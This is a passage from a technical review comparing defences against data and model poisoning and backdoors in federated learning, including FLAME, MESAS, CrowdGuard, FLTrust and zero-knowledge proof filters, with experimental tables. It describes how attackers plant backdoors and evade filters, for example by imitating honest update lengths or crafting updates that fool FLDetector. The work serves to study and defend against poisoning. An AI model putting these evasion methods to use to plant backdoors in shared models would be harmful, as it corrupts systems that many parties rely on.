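The guarantee also covers only a small number of attackers. With 20 groups, the lead can never exceed 20 votes, so the guarantee can cover at most ten attackers. Xie and colleagues, who designed PoisonedFL, consider this a major limitation of provable defences, because an attacker can easily add many fake clients. They tested FLCert with 240 fake clients and ten groups, which can guarantee a prediction against at most five attackers. Using more groups raises the limit, but each model then learns from fewer clients. Nakada and colleagues tried 16 numbers of groups for FLCert, from 1 to 100, and found that 20 gave the strongest resistance.

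A voting defence can still help when its guarantee is no longer useful. In tests with real backdoor attacks on MNIST, CARVY-FL reduced the attacks' success rate by about 50% compared with FLCert when there were eight attackers. With ten or eleven, it sometimes did worse than FLCert because attackers were in at least half of CARVY-FL's groups.

CARVY-FL's guarantee has another weakness, which random grouping avoids. The server forms the groups from the clients' updates, so a malicious client can try to influence which group it joins. It might also change how the server groups honest clients. The certificate does not account for this, because it is calculated from training without attackers. This kind of certificate seems best suited to a consortium that knows its members and can reasonably expect few attackers.

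### Updates that the server cannot inspect

Secure aggregation can hide everything but the sum of the updates by using two servers that don't share what they receive. Suppose a client wants to send 0.2. It picks 5.7 at random and sends that to one server, then sends −5.5 to the other. A second client splits 0.1 into −3.0 and 3.1. The servers' totals are 2.7 and −2.4, which add up to the correct sum of 0.3, but neither server learns either client's value.

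Comparing hidden numbers takes far more computation than adding them. As Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, the sequence of steps must not visibly depend on the data, so every comparison has to take as many steps as the worst case. This is a serious obstacle for filters such as Krum, which compare every update with the others. Clipping doesn't require comparing updates with each other. Each client can clip its own update before hiding it, although the server then needs proof of the clipping, because a malicious client could skip it.

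A client can provide that proof with commitments, which work rather like sealed envelopes. To commit to a value u, it publishes

C = uG + oH,

where G and H are public elements of a mathematical group and o is a random secret number. C hides u, and the client cannot later claim that it contained a different value. Commitments also add up, so anyone can combine the commitments to several values into a commitment to their sum.

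The client then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a value meets a condition without revealing the value. To prove that its update has length at most M, the client shows that the sum of the squared parameter changes is at most M². With M = 2, the update (3, 4) from the earlier clipping example fails because its squares add up to 25, but the clipped version passes because its squares add up to 4. The protocol must also ensure that the update in the proof is the same one that is added to the sum of the clients' updates.

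The proof also has to limit each value, because this kind of cryptography keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number. If that number were 101, the update (10, 1) would appear to have length zero, since its squares add up to 101. Real systems use much larger numbers, but without a limit on each value, an attacker could still exploit this.

Strictly speaking, a server that rejects clients without valid proofs is filtering. But an honest client can always pass by clipping its update, so it won't be excluded for having unusual data. Like ordinary clipping, though, the proof does not restrict an update's direction.

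RiseFL, which Lesaignoux and colleagues review, uses zero-knowledge proofs to check constraints on individual updates. Their own system uses similar tools instead to stop a dishonest server from misreporting the result. Their server sees every update, and they leave secure aggregation for future work. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches the average, discards updates that score below a threshold and averages the rest. It then proves to outsiders that it followed these steps, without revealing which clients it rejected or how many. Hiding the rejections also gives attackers less feedback about how to get past the filter.

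In this system, each client commits separately to its update's original length and to a version rescaled to a standard length. The optional length proof checks only the rescaled version, so an attacker could still send a very long update in a direction that passes the filter. Limiting the original length as well would probably require only one more simple proof per client. Generating and checking the server's proofs took minutes at the scales tested, and storing them took hundreds of megabytes. These demands may be acceptable for a group of hospitals, but they would be a heavy burden for a large network of phones.

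Some systems can filter hidden updates. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of its defence in which two servers jointly compare, cluster and clip updates that neither can read. The privacy protection fails if the servers collude. This version also had to use a simpler clustering method than standard FLAME to make the encrypted calculation practical. Protected hardware, which CrowdGuard uses, is another option.

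The privacy argument for limiting influence is strongest when the server sees only the sum of the updates and has no secure hardware to inspect them. Google's newer system for Gboard has such hardware, and a program inside it could in principle examine each phone's contribution. Even with the hardware, differential privacy may require clipping and noise, which also provide some protection against poisoning without further measures.

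### Poison that passes a filter

FLAME uses influence reduction to limit the damage from poisoned updates that its filter misses. Nguyen and colleagues reason that an attacker controls both the direction and length of its update, so it can make the update arbitrarily hard to detect. But an update that closely resembles honest ones usually does less damage. FLAME's filter therefore needs to remove only the high-impact updates, and the server can weaken the rest by clipping them and adding noise. A less strict filter should also reject fewer honest clients.

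FLAME's server first compares the directions of the clients' models and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them, so with ten clients the cluster needs at least six members. It rejects every model outside that cluster. FreqFed uses the same clustering method but accepts smaller clusters, which is how three attackers could defeat seven honest clients in the earlier example.

Next, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates, including those it has just rejected. Suppose three honest updates have lengths of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, and two poisoned ones have lengths of 4 and 5. The median, and therefore the limit, is 1.1. If the filter wrongly rejected the two shortest updates, the limit would still be 1.1, whereas the median of the remaining three would be 4.

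Finally, the server averages the clipped updates and adds noise proportional to the clipping limit. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much noise was needed with and without the earlier steps. Their model detected attacks in the network traffic of household devices, and 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Each cell in the table shows backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy.

| Noise level (σ) | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
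| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone completely removed the backdoor only at a level that almost halved main-task accuracy. With the filter and clipping, a tenth as much noise was enough, and the model kept its full accuracy.

The filter failed in another test, where 80 of 200 clients were malicious and each malicious client used a different share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%. The varied shares filled the gap between the honest and poisoned models, so the clustering could not separate them. The filter alone admitted all 80 poisoned updates and, judging by the reported rates, only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. Backdoor accuracy was 100%. With all three steps, about two thirds of the admitted updates were still poisoned, but backdoor accuracy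 was 0% and main-task accuracy was 100%.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that the attackers had weakened their own updates by making them resemble honest ones. That can be only part of the explanation, because the same attack planted a fully working backdoor when the server used the filter alone. Clipping and noise must have provided much of the protection. This is some of the best evidence for influence reduction, because it removed a backdoor that a filter had made easier to plant.

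An attack reported to beat FLAME may have been tested against only part of it. Researchers studying backdoors in graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, initially reported that their attacks could bypass FLAME. They had implemented only its clustering step, and later corrected their paper.

Against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, FLAME cut backdoor accuracy from 42.8% to 4.0%, but main-task accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%. FLAME fails when more than half of the clients are malicious, because the poisoned models can then form the majority cluster. Even with a minority of malicious clients, the later PoisonedFL attack made a digit classifier defended by FLAME almost useless.

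FLAME's formal guarantee is weaker than these experiments. It treats a model with enough differential privacy as free of backdoors, and sets the noise level to

σ = (S/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where S is the clipping limit. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each parameter would be about 4.8 times S. For the network-traffic model, which has about 507,000 parameters, the noise as a whole would be over 3,000 times as long as the longest update that the server allows. A usable model therefore needs a much larger ε, which makes the privacy guarantee much weaker. Nguyen and colleagues also prove the link between an update's length or direction and the noise it requires only for linear models, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

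### Filtering each layer of a model

Celtibero applies a filter and a median to each layer of a neural network separately. Molina Coronado argues that this can catch poison visible in only a few layers. Even if the filter misses the attack in some layers, removing it from others may stop the backdoor from working.

Within each layer, the server sorts the updates into two clusters by direction and gives each cluster a score:

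score = number of updates × average distance between them.

The server discards the cluster with the lower score because it assumes that attackers are fewer and, since they share a goal, more alike. Suppose one cluster has 12 updates with an average distance of 0.6, and the other has eight with an average distance of 0.1. Multiplying size by distance gives scores of 7.2 and 0.8, so the server rejects the eight. It then takes the median of the other 12, which limits the influence of any poisoned updates left among them.

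This assumption could backfire when honest clients have similar data. If the 12 honest updates had an average distance of 0.05 and the eight poisoned ones had 0.4, the scores would be 0.6 and 3.2, and the server would discard all the honest updates. The median could not help, because only poisoned values would remain. An attacker who knew the rule could try to cause this by making its updates less alike. Molina Coronado assumes that attackers do not know how the server combines updates, so the reported results do not rule out this attack.

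Those tests used handwritten digits and film reviews, covered both similar and non-IID client data, and made 40% of clients malicious. Celtibero kept main-task accuracy high and attack success low, and it outperformed several defences, including FLAME.

### Other combined defences

FLAegis, an earlier defence by some of the researchers behind the verifiable system, also filters updates before combining the rest with a robust method. Lesaignoux and colleagues compared it with their own filter and five other defences on handwritten characters, artificial data and tweet sentiment. Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious and used one of six attacks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging without an attack.

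| Defence | Type | Average loss (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLAegis | Filter and robust aggregation | 1.8 |
| Verifiable system | Filter | 2.7 |
| Median | Influence reduction | 2.8 |
| Krum | Keeps one update | 4.1 |
| Lomar | Filter | 10.4 |
| M3D-FL | Filter | 19.5 |
| SafeFL | Filter | 21.9 |

FLAegis did best even though its filter made many mistakes. In the Min-max and Min-sum attacks on the handwriting task, attackers keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. When 10% of clients were malicious, FLAegis classified only about 72% of clients correctly, but the final model stayed accurate. Lesaignoux and colleagues attribute this partly to the robust aggregation that follows the filter.

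The median was almost as good as the verifiable filter and much more reliable than Lomar, M3D-FL and SafeFL, which did well against some attacks and failed badly against others. On the handwriting task, SafeFL's accuracy fell to between 7% and 15% under three attacks, while the median generally stayed around 80%. This supports using influence reduction when the server doesn't know which attack to expect. However, the comparison measured only main-task accuracy, not backdoor accuracy.

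The verifiable system also has an optional second layer, which reweights the updates that pass its filter. Each update's weight is proportional to 1/(1 − c), where c is its cosine similarity to the average, so an update with a similarity of 0.99 counts five times as much as one with 0.95. The accuracy tests did not include this option, so its benefit is unknown. Reweighting could also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data.

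In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) have the server switch between existing defences. They consider attackers who split into groups and use different methods in the same round, or change methods between rounds. None of the existing defences they studied could handle every case. Switching improved average performance and reduced the worst failures. However, they also designed a new attack, Trapsetter, which did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks and still worked against the switching defence.

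## What the experiments show

Neither influence reduction nor filtering clearly outperforms the other in experiments that test both against the same attack. The results depend on the attack, how much the clients' data differ, and whether the server rejects the right updates. The researchers are also often testing their own defence, as in the papers that introduced MESAS and CrowdGuard.

### The MESAS tests

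Krauß and Dmitrienko trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. After 50 rounds without an attack, nine of the clients spent one round trying to plant a backdoor that responds to a small pattern of pixels. The table shows backdoor accuracy in four versions of this test:

- **Basic:** All clients hold similar data, and the attackers poison 10% of theirs.
- **Copied layer:** The attackers poison 30% of their data and copy the last layer of their model from an honest one.
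- **Imitated length:** The attackers train their models so that their updates have the same length as honest ones.
- **Different data:** The attack is the basic one, but the clients' data differ greatly.

| Defence | Basic | Copied layer | Imitated length | Different data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 42.94% | 63.54% | 83.74% | 77.37% |
| Clipping | 42.81% | 63.52% | 83.74% | 75.60% |
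| Clipping and noise | 60.66% | 75.67% | 90.37% | 64.32% |
| Median | 44.60% | 60.30% | 74.76% | 52.75% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.13% | 65.35% | 85.75% | 76.36% |
| FoolsGold | 1.85% | 63.54% | 1.85% | 76.03% |
| FLTrust | 23.08% | 45.54% | 74.71% | 81.61% |
| Krum | 83.53% | 93.14% | 89.90% | 89.07% |
| FLAME | 79.17% | 88.80% | 84.53% | 79.17% |
| MESAS | 1.85% | 1.95% | 1.85% | 2.37% |

Clipping made almost no difference to the basic attack, because the poisoned updates were not unusually long. Adding noise made the backdoor stronger in three of the four versions, for reasons that are unclear.

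FoolsGold, a weighting rule, did as well as MESAS against the basic attack, but it did so by removing all nine poisoned models, as a filter would. FLTrust roughly halved backdoor accuracy, so some of the backdoor survived its reweighting.

Krum and FLAME did worse than no defence. Both came close to the worst possible result, the 83.00% backdoor accuracy produced by averaging only the nine poisoned models. Krum was at a particular disadvantage because its guarantee requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients. With nine attackers among 20 clients, 2f + 2 equals n, so the guarantee did not apply.

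The ranking changed when attackers adapted to the defences. The version of FoolsGold in these tests examines only the last layer, so attackers who copied that layer from an honest model bypassed it completely, and backdoor accuracy was the same as with plain averaging. FLTrust still helped a little when attackers imitated the lengths of honest updates, but the backdoor worked on three quarters of triggered images. When the clients' data differed greatly, only MESAS stopped the backdoor. The median came next, but its main-task accuracy was 17%.

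MESAS remained effective in all four versions, although its designers had matched its significance level to the clients' data, which a real server cannot access. The basic attack failed by their 60% standard even without any defence, so the first column mostly compares defences against a fairly weak backdoor.

The type of backdoor also matters. When the attackers instead relabelled images of one class as another, backdoor accuracy was 49.20% with plain averaging and 48.40% with clipping. Krum, which had done badly against the pixel trigger, reduced it to 1.30%, FLAME to 2.40%, and FLTrust and MESAS to 0.20%. Relabelling is easier to detect because it changes the last layer so much.

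A defence can also protect the model without identifying the attackers well. In an untargeted attack with random labels, main-task accuracy was 57.03% with plain averaging, 62.88% with MESAS and 63.16% with FLTrust. Yet FLTrust classified only 60% of clients correctly, compared with 95% for MESAS.

Krauß and Dmitrienko object that FLTrust slows training by giving most updates, including honest ones, weights between 0.001 and 0.03. These figures are puzzling because FLTrust divides its trust scores by their sum, so the weights of 20 clients should average 0.05. If the figures are trust scores before that division, small values would not slow training by themselves.

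### The CrowdGuard test

Rieger and colleagues also had nine of 20 clients attack for one round on CIFAR-10. The clients held very different classes of image, and the trigger was a feature of the scene, such as a striped background behind a car. The attackers trained their models to resemble honest ones.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
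| Differential privacy (noise) | 80% | 50.6% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Auror | 80% | 68.4% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |
| No attack | 0% | 62.0% |

Noise reduced main-task accuracy by about 11 percentage points and left the backdoor as strong as before. The median and FoolsGold removed the backdoor but also reduced main-task accuracy to 10%, which is no better than random guessing. A model that labelled every image "frog" would also have 10% accuracy and no backdoor if the attacker wanted a different label. FoolsGold gave the attackers no influence, but it also rejected ten of the 11 honest clients. Rieger and colleagues explain that it fails when some honest clients have similar data.

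The figures are less precise than they look. Every backdoor accuracy in the table is a multiple of 20%, which would fit a test set of only five triggered images. Auror, a filter that clusters updates, flagged nobody in this round, so it should have produced the same model as plain averaging, but its main-task accuracy was about seven points higher. If two runs that kept the same updates can differ this much, small differences between defences are weak evidence that one works better than another.

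Testing a single round also puts some defences at a disadvantage. FoolsGold, for instance, has no client history to draw on. But a single round cannot show whether the small amount of poison that clipping or reweighting lets through would build up later.

### Poisoned data at a water plant

A more recent paper, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026), measures both how much poison a defence lets through and how much harm results. To detect attacks on a water-treatment plant, its model learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm when new readings don't fit. Three of the ten clients trained the model on false data so that it would treat certain attacks on the plant as normal.

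The researchers measured harm by recall, here the share of readings during the targeted attacks that set off an alarm. They compared each result with the recall from training on the seven honest clients alone. The table covers four ways of poisoning the data, including replaying recordings of real attacks and shifting the records of pumps and valves by five minutes.

| Defence | Poisoned updates admitted | Recall lost (percentage points) |
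| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Clipping | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

Admitting less poison did not reliably reduce the harm. Trimmed mean kept out about two thirds of the poison but still lost more than five points in three of the four attacks, within the median's range. Krum admitted no poisoned updates but lost the most, 9.2 points however the attackers poisoned their data. Nijsse and colleagues explain that this loss came from relying on a single client's update. A filter can therefore exclude every attacker and still produce a poor model if it also discards nearly all the honest clients.

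FLTrust had the smallest losses overall, but its server had clean data from the same plant as the clients, an unusually good match. FoolsGold was much less reliable. In an attack that used optimisation to choose false sensor readings, it admitted all the poisoned updates and lost 6.0 points.

These results average only three runs, but the researchers repeated the replay attack 20 times. With plain averaging, 11 of the 20 runs lost at least one point of recall, and those runs lost 11.7 points on average. With FLTrust, only five runs lost at least one point, and they lost 2.2 points on average. With FoolsGold, eight runs did, and they lost 10.6 points on average, so when FoolsGold failed, recall fell nearly as much as with no defence.

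The losses are large relative to the model's original ability to detect the targeted attacks. Across the 20 runs, recall averaged 19.8% without poisoning and 13.3% with it. An operator who checked only the overall F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, would have missed the poisoning, because F1 hardly changed, from 0.771 to 0.773.

When the attackers trained on honest data and altered their updates instead, FLTrust never lost more than 1.5 points. Plain averaging lost 7.1 points when the attackers reversed their updates and 8.8 when they scaled them up. Krum lost more than 14 points under two other attacks.

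Nijsse and colleagues propose a filter on the training data as a defence. It checks whether the readings obey physical rules, such as that the water level in a tank must change in line with the measured flow. A client can prove that its data pass without revealing them, and the server excludes any client that fails. The filter rejected all the poisoned data in the four attacks above, but it accepted every client that altered only its update, because those clients' data were genuine.

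The researchers also tested attackers who knew the rules and adjusted their false data to satisfy them. These adjustments alone reduced the harm by 55%, averaged over five ways of combining updates, because they distorted the data that the attackers wanted the model to learn. The filter raised the reduction to 78% (95% confidence interval: 57% to 97%), although it caught an average of only 1.1 of the three attackers.

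The benefit depended on how many attackers the filter excluded. When it excluded none, harm fell by 19% to 40%. When it excluded one, harm fell by 75% to 86%, and when it excluded all three, the harm disappeared. This is good evidence that excluding even some attackers can help a lot, provided the filter keeps the honest clients. In this experiment it rejected none of them.

A client can get past the filter by proving that one set of data is honest and then training on another. The filter also needs a process with known physical rules and enough sensors to check them. With five rules instead of nine, it caught an average of 0.5 attackers and gave no statistically significant benefit beyond what came from the attackers' own adjustments.

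### Averages over many attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 defences with plain averaging, using the same 15 attacks for each. The table shows average results for handwritten digits (MNIST). The first two columns cover seven attacks, mostly backdoors, that try to produce particular wrong answers. The last column covers eight attacks meant to damage the model as a whole.

| Defence | Success of targeted attacks | Main-task accuracy, targeted attacks | Main-task accuracy, untargeted attacks |
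| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 76.7% | 89.6% | 62.4% |
| Clipping | 75.6% | 91.5% | 77.9% |
| CRFL | 76.0% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 89.0% | 59.1% |
| Geometric median | 62.5% | 94.8% | 59.5% |
| Median | 42.4% | 90.1% | 72.5% |
| FoolsGold | 47.9% | 49.9% | 70.3% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 88.4% | 58.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 92.7% | 57.2% |
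| FLAME | 22.2% | 95.3% | 76.6% |

Influence-reduction methods had both the best and the worst results against targeted attacks. FLTrust let the fewest succeed, while clipping and CRFL were hardly better than plain averaging. The filters fell in between, much closer to FLTrust.

Clipping did almost nothing against targeted attacks but raised accuracy by more than 15 points against untargeted ones. Krum stopped many targeted attacks but did slightly worse than plain averaging against untargeted ones. An operator who expects mainly one kind of attack could reasonably choose the defence that did better against it. FLAME, a combined defence, did fairly well against both kinds.

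Krum's result here differs greatly from its 83.53% in the MESAS test. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many attacks, some of them easy for Krum to detect, and trained for many rounds instead of measuring a single one. Krum can therefore do much worse against a particular backdoor than its average suggests.

The settings may also have put some defences at a disadvantage. FoolsGold did not run properly on CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that don't adapt to the task. Clipping's success also depends heavily on the chosen limit, and a different limit might have moved it well up the table.

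Differences between defences were smaller on CIFAR-10. Against untargeted attacks, average accuracy was 72.0% with FLTrust, 68.8% with the median, 67.4% with FLAME, 65.4% with clipping and 60.2% with Krum, compared with 57.2% for plain averaging.

Zhang and colleagues also combine the two goals of a defence against targeted attacks into one score:

robustness = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success.

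A perfect defence scores 2. A defence that keeps 95% of the model's accuracy but lets 20% of targeted attacks succeed scores 0.95 + 1 − 0.20 = 1.75, about what the best defences achieved overall. When clients had similar data, the leading defences scored about 1.8, and all of them were filters or included one. When their data differed (non-IID), the best scores fell to about 1.6, and FLTrust became one of the leading defences.

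FLTrust's strong results depend partly on the choice of attacks. The benchmark did not include PoisonedFL, which made a digit classifier defended by FLTrust almost useless. FLTrust's server also had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Khan and colleagues found six common faults in the 50 papers they reviewed: simple attacks, IID data, easy datasets, slow training methods, few clients, and scores that don't show differences between clients. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, only 24% tested the large, changing populations typical of phones, and only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients.

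Repeat experiments with trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover tested how much these choices matter. When a fifth of clients were malicious, an untargeted attack barely affected an MNIST digit classifier that used trimmed mean, but it reduced accuracy by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. A good result on MNIST may therefore be due more to the dataset than to the defence, which is a reason to treat the table of MNIST averages with caution.

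Filters can also look better on easy data. Khan and colleagues added small errors to clients' data and tested whether FLDetector could still identify the attackers. FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or on pictures of clothing, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by thousands of people. Honest updates differ more from one another on that dataset, so poisoned ones are easier to hide.

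An attack designed for FLDetector defeated it even on MNIST. The malicious clients calculated the updates that FLDetector would predict for them and added a harmful change small enough to look like an ordinary prediction error. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, FLDetector missed all of them and flagged 45% of the honest clients. Removing the flagged clients would raise the attackers' share from 20% to 31%. With a faster training method, FLDetector still missed every attacker but flagged only 1% of the honest clients.

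The training method can also change how strong an attack seems. In an earlier study of FedRecover, an attack reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of training, with clients taking only one small step per round. Khan and colleagues let clients do more training between rounds and needed only 50 rounds. The same attack reduced accuracy from 98% to 96%, because the attackers had far fewer rounds in which to do damage. Training over many rounds could therefore make any defence that lets a little poison through in each round look worse than it would be in practice.

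Overall accuracy can hide harm to particular groups. In one test, Khan and colleagues gave one class of CIFAR-10 images ten times as many training examples as each of the others. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was 27%. This problem is especially relevant to defences that ignore clients with unusual data.

These repeat tests don't show which family of defences the faults favour. None of the three defences tested is a weighting rule, and the attacks were untargeted, so the results provide little evidence about the backdoors that reweighting might leave behind.

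The number of clients may be the most important factor in applying any of these results. Khan and colleagues also trained a language model on posts from more than 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Their attack seriously damaged plain averaging when 20% of the clients were malicious, which would require about 60,000 compromised devices. When fewer than 2% were malicious, the attack had no measurable effect, even without a defence. Tests in which nearly half of the clients are malicious therefore provide little evidence about systems of that size. Backdoors may need far fewer attackers, however, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted theirs while controlling only 1% of the clients.
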